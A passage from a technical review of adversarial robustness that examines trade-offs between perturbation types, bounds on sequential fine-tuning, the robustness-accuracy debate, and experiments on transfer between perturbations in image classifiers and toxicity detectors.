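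The two perturbation sets are an ℓ∞ limit of $2\eta$, or 0.06 in this example, and an ℓ1 limit of 2. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every noisy feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which makes the whole set look as if it came from that class, but can hardly affect $x_0$. An ℓ1 attacker can spend the entire budget on $x_0$ and turn a 1 into a −1. Spending it on the noisy features would be useless, because their sum is typically around 300 in size and the attack can change it by at most 2. Two obvious classifiers therefore have opposite robustness profiles:

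| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of noisy features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

No classifier can combine the strengths of these two. Suppose the ℓ∞ attack reverses the noisy features of an input with label +1, and the ℓ1 attack reverses the $x_0$ of an input with label −1. Both attacked inputs now have an $x_0$ typical of +1 and noisy features typical of −1. They follow exactly the same distribution but have opposite correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the two robust accuracies add up to at most 100%. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack has at most 10% under the ℓ1 attack.

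This is the worst case for test-and-retrain. A model that relies on $x_0$ is robust to ℓ∞ attacks and weak on ℓ1 attacks, so a hard split would train it on ℓ1 attacks alone. If that training worked, the model would switch to the noisy features and become robust to ℓ1 attacks but weak on ℓ∞ attacks. Graded weights could produce a compromise between the two types but could not raise the average above 50%, which a classifier that always predicts "+1" already reaches.

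Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts of the image. They arrange the features in a grid, make $x_0$ a normally distributed feature, and let the attacker hide it among the noisy features by moving it to one of $N$ positions. With $N = 49$ (shifts of up to three pixels) and $\alpha = 2$, one classifier can keep its error under 10% for the ℓ∞ attack and another can for the shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

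Whether two types exclude each other also depends on their strengths. In a further example, Tramèr and Boneh lower the ℓ∞ limit from $2\eta$ to $1.5\eta$ and raise the ℓ1 limit from 2 to 3, with $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0$ at about 97.7%. A classifier can now withstand both attacks on at least 65% of inputs:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}\,x_i\right)$$

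The classifier uses only the sign of $x_0$, which limits the damage an ℓ1 attacker can do by changing that feature, and the weaker ℓ∞ attack no longer fully reverses the noisy features. A tester who sets attack strengths slightly too high could therefore create a conflict that wouldn't exist at realistic strengths.

Real images probably don't meet the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that the evidence for the label comes in two separate parts and that each attack can completely reverse one of them. In a photograph, shape, colour and texture all depend on many overlapping pixels, so it is far from clear that either attack can reverse all of one part without affecting the rest. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that current networks are vulnerable because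 they learn superficial patterns that share some properties with these distributions.

On CIFAR-10, the conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks looks partial. Of the networks that Croce and Hein fine-tuned on both, the most robust went from 65.6% to 54.3% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and from 8.1% to 58.3% against ℓ1 attacks. The drop in ℓ∞ accuracy is consistent with some competition between the two. But the final accuracies sum to 112.6%, which would be impossible if the attacks excluded each other as they do in the artificial task.

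### How ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness can give ℓ2 robustness

Robustness to some perturbation types can bring robustness to others. Croce and Hein (2019) showed in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* that a linear classifier robust to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks must also have some robustness to ℓ2 attacks. They later based their fine-tuning scheme on this result.

A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and chooses the class by its sign. Suppose the score for some image is $m$ away from zero. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the pixel with the largest weight, which moves the score by $\epsilon_1 \max_i |w_i|$. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel and moves it by $\epsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i|$. If the classifier resists both, $m$ is larger than either amount, and so $m^2$ is larger than their product. Since $\sum_i w_i^2$ is never more than $\max_i |w_i|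 \cdot \sum_i |w_i|$, it follows that

$$m^2 > \epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty \sum_i w_i^2$$

An ℓ2 attacker can move the score by at most $\epsilon_2\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The classifier therefore resists every ℓ2 attack up to a size of at least $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$.

Croce and Hein's formula gives the exact value, which is very slightly larger:

$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \beta + \beta^2}}$$

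where $\beta$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. For the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 and 8/255, the ratio is 382.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The denominator is $\sqrt{382.25}$, or about 19.55, and $\epsilon_2$ comes to 0.614. (The fine-tuning paper prints 0.6178, which seems to be a slip and makes no difference to the argument.) The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, so a linear classifier that withstands the other two attacks needs no ℓ2 training at all. The limits that Croce and Hein use for ImageNet, 255 for ℓ1 and 4/255 for ℓ∞, give almost exactly their ℓ2 limit of 2.

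The result depends on a linear classifier's boundary being flat. A flat boundary that doesn't cross the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ set around an image can't cross any straight line between points in the two sets either. These lines make up the convex hull of the two sets, which contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.614. A non-linear classifier's boundary can bend inwards and cut through the space between the two sets, so robustness is guaranteed only inside the sets themselves. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits there has a radius of only 0.218, less than half the usual limit.

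Tramèr and Boneh's non-linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on at least 65% of inputs. But an attacker can combine an ℓ∞ perturbation at two-thirds strength with an ℓ1 perturbation at one-third strength, a mixture that lies in the convex hull of the two attack sets. This removes all information about the label from the input, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. Against a linear classifier, such mixtures are no stronger than the separate attacks.

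Many image networks lie between these cases because they are piecewise linear: the input space divides into regions, and the network is linear within each. In the 2019 paper, Croce and Hein prove a version of the rule for such networks. It replaces each attack limit with the distance from the image to the nearest edge of its region or to the decision boundary, whichever is closer. If the regions are small, the guaranteed ℓ2 robustness is also small. Croce and Hein designed a training method that enlarges the regions, but it works only for small networks and fairly small limits.

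For ordinary networks, Croce and Hein conjecture that the linear rule holds approximately, and one experiment supports this. They fine-tuned the same ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network with several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits, chosen so that the linear rule always gave an ℓ2 radius of about 0.62. The radius guaranteed without assuming linearity ranged from 0.13 to 0.44 across the pairs. The fine-tuned networks had similar ℓ2 robustness, as the linear rule predicts. The linear rule is therefore a useful approximation, though the experiment covered only one architecture and data set.

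If a classifier is weak against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, a tester can try training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ alone and then check whether robustness to ℓ2 has also improved. The argument for this shortcut covers only norm-bounded perturbations, so it doesn't apply to fog or blur.

### A bound on training for one type after another

The results so far concern which classifiers can exist. Wang and colleagues instead ask what happens to an existing model when training on attack type $p$ gives way to training on attack type $q$. They define the risk for each type, $\mathcal{R}_p$ and $\mathcal{R}_q$, as the average loss under the most damaging perturbation of that type, and $\mathcal{R}_{avg}$ as the mean of the two. Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters after training on $p$, and let $\Delta\theta$ be the change that training on $q$ then makes. The change in average risk is approximately bounded by

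$$\Delta\mathcal{R}_{avg} \lesssim -\|\nabla\mathcal{R}_{avg}(\theta_1)\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the expected improvement. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{R}_{avg}$ measures how steeply average risk changes with the parameters, and $\psi$ is the angle between it and the gradient of $q$'s risk. At an angle of zero, training on $q$ moves the parameters in the direction that lowers average risk fastest. At 90 degrees the improvement is zero, and at larger angles the first term becomes an expected increase in average risk.

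The second term is the possible damage from curvature. A gradient describes the slope at one point, and the slope changes as the parameters move. The number $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the average risk in any direction, so this term assumes the worst. It also grows with the square of the parameter change, whereas the improvement grows only in proportion to it. Beyond some distance, the possible damage is larger than the improvement. The bound stays below zero if

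$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla\mathcal{R}_{avg}(\theta_1)\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}, \qquad \psi < 90^\circ$$

With an illustrative gradient length of 1 and a curvature of 10, the safe limit is 0.2 at 0 degrees, 0.1 at 60 degrees and about 0.035 at 80 degrees. Doubling the curvature halves each limit.

Wang and colleagues' verbal explanation of the angle $\psi$ is backwards. They attribute degradation to "strong gradient alignment ($\psi$ is relatively large)", along with excessive parameter change and large curvature. But a large angle means the gradients are poorly aligned, and the formula gives a lower safe limit in that case. The formula is right, and the phrase should presumably be "weak gradient alignment".

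The angle can also be small when $p$ and $q$ conflict. The gradient of the average is half the sum of the gradients for $p$ and $q$. If training on $p$ has nearly converged, $p$'s gradient is close to zero, so the average gradient points almost the same way as $q$'s. The conflict appears in the curvature instead, since $p$'s risk rises more and more steeply as the model moves away from a good solution for $p$.

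"Safe" refers only to the average of the two risks. If training lowers the risk for $q$ by 0.3 and raises the risk for $p$ by 0.2, the average falls by 0.05 and the step counts as safe, even though the model now handles $p$ worse. A tester who cares about union accuracy, or about keeping $p$ in the robust group, needs a stricter condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger change may still lower average risk if the parameters move in a direction with much less curvature than $\lambda_{\max}$. Wang and colleagues measured a net loss after sequential fine-tuning, but this doesn't prove that the model crossed the limit, because a bound of this kind doesn't identify the cause of a loss.

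The condition is also local, because the derivation assumes one small step along $q$'s negative gradient and drops the higher-order terms. Three epochs of fine-tuning take many steps, and the gradient, angle and curvature can change at each one. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating these quantities from small batches but treating the results as guidance.

Even so, the formula implies that some kinds of fine-tuning are safer than others. A low learning rate or a short run keeps the parameter change small. Mixing the types also helps. A hard split with $q$ as the only weak type follows $q$'s gradient alone, whereas graded weighting adds some of $p$'s gradient. This turns the update towards the average gradient and reduces the angle between them, which is zero when the weights are equal. Putting more weight on the weak type therefore speeds up progress on that type but makes the update less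 safe for the average.

### The case that robustness costs clean accuracy

The artificial task with one strong clue and many noisy features first served to show a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this task has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\delta$$

under an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of at least $2\eta$. When the strong clue is right 95% of the time, the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95%, both can be equal, and a classifier that uses only $x_0$ achieves this.

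This happens because $x_0$ is misleading for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of those inputs right, so it must usually follow the noisy features when they disagree with $x_0$. The ℓ∞ attack produces this disagreement on inputs where $x_0$ was right. More training data can't help, because the conflict is a property of the distribution.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition, which requires the correct label to stay the same. It uses a two-feature version of the problem, with the noisy feature centred on 3 for one class and −3 for the other. Suppose the strong feature already indicates the wrong class and the attack moves the noisy feature from 3 to −3. Both features now favour the other class, so even an ideal classifier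 that knew the distribution would choose it, and it is questionable whether the correct label is still the original one. The same doubt applies to the ℓ∞ attack in Tramèr and Boneh's proof. With $\alpha = 3$, the reversed noisy features usually outweigh $x_0$, so the attacked input is more likely to come from the other class.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe the trade-off through an identity that holds for any classifier:

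$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when they are unperturbed but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to push them across. It equals the drop in the maximum-drop sorting rule. For example, the network that Croce and Hein started from had 83.7% clean accuracy and 48.1% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, so its natural error was 16.3%, its boundary error 35.6% and its robust error 51.9%.

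Zhang and colleagues give an example in which reducing either natural error or boundary error increases the other. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes as wide as the attack limit, with labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. Their training method, TRADES, has a parameter that balances natural error against boundary error. In this example, one extreme of the parameter leads towards the stripe classifier and the other towards the constant one.

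The identity alone doesn't imply a trade-off, since it allows both terms to be zero. The conflict in the example arises because the classes lie too close together for the attack limit.

### The reply from well-separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest image with a different label. If every such distance is more than twice the attack limit, no two images of different classes can be perturbed into the same image.

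| Image set | Twice the usual ℓ∞ limit | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Smallest distance between training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.812 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.180 |

All the distances are large enough, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet classes). The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 is 0.212, well above the required 0.062.

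Yang and colleagues then prove that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to attacks of size up to $r$. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An attack of size $r$ leaves the input within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so the classifier can keep the correct label. Its scores also change slowly as the input moves. This property is called local Lipschitzness, and Yang and colleagues recommend that training methods encourage it.

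Building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, and a training set contains only a few of them. So the theorem proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists but doesn't give a way to learn it from data. The distances were also measured on particular image datasets, and unseen images of different classes may lie closer together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such pairs must be rare because they don't appear in the test sets.

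They attribute the observed trade-off to training methods. The robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of the methods and improved both clean and robust test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

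The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, because the normal distributions in that task overlap. Tsipras and colleagues also allow that a perfect classifier may exist for a real data set. But they argue that current networks may still get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and lose that part when robust training stops them from using those features.

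Both accounts are consistent with a drop in clean accuracy when a classifier is fine-tuned on its weak types with present methods. If Yang and colleagues are right, the drop should shrink as training generalises better. Tsipras and colleagues' account implies that some of it should remain no matter how good the training or how large the data set, if real classes resemble the artificial ones they analysed.

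In the artificial task, the effect on clean accuracy should also depend on which attack type is repaired. A model that relies on $x_0$ has 95% clean accuracy and is weak on ℓ1 attacks. Training it on those attacks would teach it to use the noisy features, which would raise its clean accuracy to 99.9% but collapse its ℓ∞ robustness. Repairing an ℓ∞ weakness in a model that relies on the noisy features would instead lower its clean accuracy.

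Neither account shows what happens with many perturbation types. Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between classes, but robustness to several types at once requires stronger separation. For example, an ℓ∞ attack on an image of one class must never produce the same image as an ℓ1 attack on an image of another class. In Tramèr and Boneh's task, this overlap makes robustness to the two attacks mutually exclusive. Pixel distances are even less informative about fog or blur, which can change an image far more than any of these attack limits allow without changing its correct label.

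## Experiments that train on one perturbation type and test on others

Theory doesn't settle how often perturbation types conflict in real networks, but researchers can test this by training on one type and measuring accuracy on the others. The full version of the experiment starts with a list of types and one copy of the same trained model for each. The researcher fine-tunes every copy on a different type, then tests every copy on the whole list. If $a_{0j}$ is the starting model's accuracy on type $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy of the copy trained on type $i$, the results form a matrix with the entries

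$$M_{ij} = a_{ij} - a_{0j}$$

Suppose training on fog raises accuracy under fog from 50% to 65% and lowers accuracy under blur from 66% to 58%. The fog row then has +15 points in the fog column and −8 in the blur column. Entries on the diagonal show how much accuracy changed on the same type used for training. Elsewhere, a positive entry means that robustness carried over to another type, and a negative one means that training lowered accuracy on it.

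Each row shows how training on one perturbation type affects performance on all the types tested. The column for a weak type shows how much each training type improves it, and training on the weak type itself isn't always best.

With 11 types, the experiment takes 11 fine-tuning runs and 132 accuracy measurements, including those of the starting model. Another copy, fine-tuned only on unperturbed images, would be a useful control. A robust model may lose robustness simply because its earlier adversarial training has stopped, and without this control the loss would look like damage from training on the new type.

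### An 11-type matrix for a robust model

The net loss that Wang and colleagues found with their ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network comes from a matrix showing how training on each perturbation type changes accuracy on every type. It is the largest such matrix for the sort of model that test-and-retrain usually starts from. Its 11 types are the three ℓp attacks and eight "semantic" attacks, which optimise a recognisable change such as fog or pixelation. Wang and colleagues trained on each type for three epochs. Wood adds a wood-grain pattern, and Gabor adds striped noise. The table gives changes in robust accuracy in percentage points, assuming the published entries are fractions. Rows are the training types, columns are the test types, and the diagonal is in bold.

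| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Wood | Elastic | Pixel | Snow | Gabor | JPEG | Blur | Fog | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | **5.8** | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.5 | −3.2 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 1.3 | −17.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 30.3 |
| ℓ2 | −10.5 | **4.1** | 14.2 | −0.6 | 12.7 | −4.3 | 1.4 | −8.3 | 11.7 | 7.9 | −8.5 | 19.8 |
| ℓ1 | 3.7 | 8.5 | **19.2** | 9.1 | 2.8 | −4.6 | 8.9 | −2.5 | −7.9 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 57.9 |
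| Wood | −21.2 | −29.8 | −30.1 | **9.7** | 20.5 | −15.1 | −3.3 | −9.1 | 14.9 | −34.6 | −20.8 | −118.9 |
| Elastic | −5.2 | −3.0 | −8.1 | 11.3 | **1.8** | 15.2 | −2.5 | 12.3 | −23.3 | 7.6 | −9.6 | −3.5 |
| Pixel | −6.9 | −6.7 | −1.7 | −12.6 | 0.2 | **−5.7** | −15.4 | 18.8 | −0.3 | −10.4 | −9.7 | −50.4 |
| Snow | −1.1 | −3.3 | 1.0 | −1.8 | −18.8 | −4.5 | **4.0** | −38.5 | 23.5 | −11.7 | 13.3 | −37.9 |
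| Gabor | 26.1 | 21.0 | 14.3 | −16.6 | 21.3 | −2.8 | −13.2 | **12.3** | −18.3 | 29.7 | −2.7 | 71.1 |
| JPEG | −15.3 | −13.6 | −8.4 | −15.7 | −14.2 | −5.7 | −1.3 | 14.5 | **−7.1** | −24.9 | −7.4 | −99.1 |
| Blur | 8.9 | 5.9 | −1.8 | −4.7 | 10.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −6.4 | −20.1 | **0.5** | 3.7 | −5.6 |
| Fog | −8.8 | −7.5 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −16.3 | −1.2 | 13.5 | −1.8 | 15.7 | −9.8 | **2.6** | −21.5 |
| Sum | −24.5 | −16.7 | 1.6 | −21.2 | 17.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 | −7.4 | −28.5 | −30.3 | −20.5 | −157.8 |

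Training on a perturbation type raised accuracy under that same type for nine of the 11 types, but the average gain was only 4.3 points. Accuracy fell for the other two, pixelation and JPEG attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness is unstable early in fine-tuning and that more epochs might help. Their longer runs on SVHN fit this explanation, since accuracy fluctuated a good deal over roughly the first six epochs.

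The published entries add up to −1.578, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the types interfere with each other. The mean loss over the 121 cells is only 1.3 points, but individual entries range from −38.5 to +29.7 points, and 52 of them are positive. Without the diagonal entries, which measure the repairs rather than the side effects, the mean loss is 1.9 points.

Averaging by kind of attack brings out a pattern that the overall mean hides:

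| Trained on | Mean change on ℓp attacks | Mean change on semantic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp attacks | +6.3 | +2.1 |
| Semantic attacks | −4.0 | −2.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on ℓp attacks tends to help with semantic attacks, while training on most semantic attacks impairs ℓp robustness. ℓp training helped in 15 of the 24 tests on semantic attacks, and semantic training hurt in 18 of the 24 tests on ℓp attacks. Training on Gabor attacks is the main exception, with gains of 14 to 26 points on all three ℓp norms.

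### One chain of training runs

The order of the training may explain part of this pattern. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as sequential, and the sizes of the entries suggest that each run continued from the previous one. They took their starting network from Croce and Hein, whose ℓ∞-trained network had only 7.7% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. The wood row shows a loss of 30.1 points of ℓ1 accuracy, which is more than a fresh copy of such a network had to lose. The loss is possible if the runs followed the order of the rows, because the first three runs had already raised ℓ1 accuracy by 37.5 points.

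Because the runs are chained, each row starts from a different model. The three ℓp runs came first, when there was little new robustness to lose, and the wood run came just after ℓp accuracy had peaked. Gabor's large gains also look less remarkable given the order, since the four runs before it had lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by a total of 34.4 points and Gabor training restored 26.1 of them. Wang and colleagues describe Gabor as unusually good for broad robustness, but another type in the same position might have done as well.

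The column sums, however, are easier to interpret in a chain, because the changes in each column add up to the difference in accuracy between the first model and the last, regardless of the order of the runs. After 33 epochs, the network was less accurate than at the start on nine of the 11 types, with an average loss of 14.3 points per type. It gained 17.4 points on elastic distortion and 1.6 on ℓ1 attacks. The matrix is therefore good evidence against fine-tuning on one type after another, but weaker evidence about how fine-tuning on any single type would affect a fresh copy of the starting model.

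The same caution applies to choosing training types from the columns. In 10 of the 11 columns (all but ℓ1), the largest gain came from training on a type other than the one tested. For example, elastic training raised accuracy under pixelation by 15.2 points, while training on pixelation lowered it by 5.7. If this held for fresh copies of the model, training directly on the weak type would often be a poor choice. But part of each gain may be recovery from an earlier loss, so anyone using this result should first repeat the relevant runs from the same starting model.

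### Ordinary networks and natural perturbations

In 2020, Gulshad and colleagues used a design closer to training a separate copy of the network on each perturbation type, starting from networks with no robustness training. They used five image collections: birds, cars, animals, a broader set with 230 classes, and CIFAR-10. For each collection, they trained networks on unperturbed images plus either ℓ∞ attacks or one of their six natural perturbations, at the strengths calibrated to a 10-point loss. They report 320 experiments, which would match testing eight networks (seven retrained and one standard) on eight kinds of input in each of the five collections.

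The paper gives its results as plots and descriptions. They amount to the following for natural perturbations that a network hadn't trained on:

| Trained on | Effect on the other natural perturbations |
|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | Helped with nearly all, except Gaussian noise, and wave distortion on CIFAR-10 |
| Occlusion | Helped with nearly all, except Gaussian noise and wave distortion on CIFAR-10 |
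| Wave distortion | Helped with all, except for a slight loss under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 |
| Gaussian blur | Mixed: full recovery under elastic distortion on CIFAR-10, but further losses under Gaussian noise |
| Saturation | Little change |
| Gaussian noise | Least help, with further losses on the animal photographs |
| ℓ∞ attacks | Further losses, in some cases doubling the original 10 points |

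Training on elastic distortion, wave distortion and occlusion carried over best. Training on all six natural perturbations also helped against the ℓ∞ attack, recovering the whole 10-point loss on birds and cars and cutting it to about 2 or 3 points on the animals and the 230-class set. This is almost the reverse of the 11-type matrix, where most semantic training reduced ℓp robustness.

*Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), a follow-up published a year later, added a sixth dataset and trained on clean images before adding perturbed ones. It mostly confirmed the earlier findings, except that ℓ∞ training helped somewhat on the two datasets with broad classes. On CIFAR-10, for instance, ℓ∞ training now helped under occlusion and Gaussian noise but nearly doubled the loss under blur.

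The second paper also shows how mild the ℓ∞ attack was. Its figures for CIFAR-10 include the mean squared difference between the clean and perturbed images, and the results of a single network trained on four perturbations at once:

| Type | In the training? | Mean squared pixel change | Accuracy change before training | Accuracy change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack | no | 0.02 | −10.2 | +1.4 |
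| Elastic distortion | yes | 54.31 | −10.6 | −3.1 |
| Occlusion | yes | 199.73 | −10.2 | −0.6 |
| Gaussian noise | yes | 11.79 | −10.1 | −1.7 |
| Saturation | yes | 269.71 | −10.4 | −0.2 |
| Wave distortion | no | 602.61 | −10.2 | −5.1 |
| Gaussian blur | no | 18.20 | −10.5 | −3.6 |

Both accuracy columns give the difference from the standard network's accuracy on clean images, in percentage points. The pixel changes are evidently on a scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ attack at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 can shift every value by 8, which gives a mean squared change of 64, about 3,200 times that of the attack in the table. An attack at the usual limit reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero, so the attack in the table had to be much smaller to cause only a 10-point loss. Natural training may well protect against such small attacks and give no protection at 8/255.

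The +1.4 for the ℓ∞ attack is suspicious for another reason. The same network gained 1.6 points on clean images, so the attack lowered its accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Such a small drop would be expected if the testers reused adversarial images made for the original network. Gulshad and Smeulders define the attack for the standard classifier and don't mention repeating it against the retrained one, so the figure may only reflect a weak attack.

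The results for natural perturbations don't have this problem, because nobody optimises a blur or an occlusion against the network. They are still useful as early evidence that the benefits of training on geometric changes and occlusion can carry over to many other perturbation types. But they come from 2020 and 2021 and from one convolutional architecture, ResNet-152, and newer networks may behave differently.

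Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found almost no carry-over between blur and noise in a different architecture. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, they fine-tuned six copies of ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides an image into patches and processes them together. They trained each copy on 10,000 ImageNet images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three severities. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the perturbations are ordinary corruptions.

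Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% for the original network to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3% for the copies trained at severities 1, 2 and 4. The lightest blur gave about three-quarters of the largest gain, so robustness carried over between strengths of the same corruption. The noise-trained copies followed the same trend on noisy images. When Gao and colleagues tested the blur-trained copies on noise and the noise-trained copies on blur, accuracy hardly changed. It hardly changed on clean images either.

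The fine-tuned networks apparently learned something narrower than a general reliance on coarse shapes. Such a reliance might have helped with both blur and noise, since blur removes fine detail and noise adds false detail. Gao and colleagues looked for an explanation using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. The features of an image and its blurred version were about as similar after fine-tuning as before, but the correct class emerged at an earlier layer. This suggests that fine-tuning made a limited adjustment to existing features, which could also explain the lack of damage.

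Gao and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points at these accuracies, so they could have missed small effects in either direction. They also compared only two corruptions. They leave transfer between corruptions of the same family to future work, although carry-over seems most likely there.

### When training barely repairs its own type

When fine-tuning on an attack barely improves a classifier's resistance to that attack, its side effects are hard to judge. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) provides an example, using three attacks on an ImageNet classifier already trained for robustness to corruptions. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning (APT) uses an image generator to reproduce a photograph, then adjusts the generator until the classifier mislabels the result. The new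 image still looks realistic, but a crab's tail may have changed colour or an insect may be missing an eye. The other two attacks were PGD and SSAH, the latter of which makes pixel changes that are hard to see.

The researchers used each attack to alter 50,000 training images, then fine-tuned the classifier on each attack's images separately and on the combined images. They then generated new attacks against every resulting classifier, using 3,000 test images.

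| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy under APT | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SSAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| APT | 60.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| PGD | 51.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| SSAH | 54.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| All three | 56.5% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Christensen and colleagues' results only partly support their claims that training on one attack improves accuracy under it and reduces accuracy under the others, and that training on all three improves performance. Training on PGD lowered accuracy under APT by 6.5 points, and training on SSAH lowered it by 3.1, but training on APT did not lower accuracy under PGD or SSAH. Training on all three lowered accuracy under APT by 1.2 points, and average accuracy over the three attacks went from 20.3% before any fine-tuning to 20.1%.

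Accuracy under PGD rose by only 0.6 percentage points after PGD training, or about 18 of the 3,000 images, probably because the classifier trained on a fixed set of attacked images and no new attacks were generated as it changed. Generating new attacks during training would be very slow with APT, which Christensen and colleagues say takes around five minutes to run. If that is the time for one image, attacking 50,000 images once would take more than 4,000 hours on a single machine.

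The very low starting accuracies also limit how far accuracy can fall. Accuracy under SSAH started at 0.7%, so it could drop by at most 0.7 points. The near-zero changes in the last two columns therefore don't show that training on one attack leaves robustness to the others intact. Only the APT column had room for a substantial loss, and the losses appeared there.

### Perturbed text

The same design works for text classifiers, with misspellings and added phrases in place of pixel changes. *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to detectors of rude or hateful comments. Its dataset has about 38,000 comments, half of them toxic, and covers nine types of perturbation. Five insert, remove, repeat or swap characters, or replace them with similar-looking ones. Another masks letters with symbols, and another replaces phrases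 with abbreviations. The last two put text in front of the unchanged comment, either random harmless words or a claim to be an expert such as a scientist.

Kang and colleagues perturbed the words that contribute most to a toxicity score and kept only the comments that a detector then misclassified. The perturbations therefore fall between corruptions and attacks, because simple rules generate them but the examples are selected for causing a model to fail. This selection also makes the starting accuracy low by construction. They perturbed harmless comments in the same way as toxic ones, so a detector couldn't succeed by treating odd spelling as a sign of toxicity.

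They fine-tuned a separate detector on each of the nine perturbation types and tested it on the others, and also trained one detector on all nine. They mainly conclude that detectors tuned on particular perturbations do poorly on types they weren't trained on. This is closer to the blur and noise result than to the broad carry-over from elastic distortion. Poor transfer is unsurprising between the more dissimilar types, since learning to read "idoit" as "idiot" doesn't teach a detector to ignore an irrelevant opening sentence.

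Kang and colleagues consider the case where new perturbations arrive over time, much like the chain of training runs on CIFAR-10. They keep some examples of each earlier type. While the detector learns a new type, an extra term in the loss encourages it to represent the stored examples as it did before. This can protect what the detector learned about earlier types without repeating all the earlier training.

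### Why the studies disagree

The results of these experiments range from broad transfer to no transfer to serious loss of existing robustness. Much of the disagreement comes from how robust the starting models already were. Wang and colleagues began with an ℓ∞-robust network, so fine-tuning could reduce that robustness. The vision transformer had no adversarial training, and the ImageNet classifier had almost no robustness to PGD or SSAH, so they had little robustness to lose.

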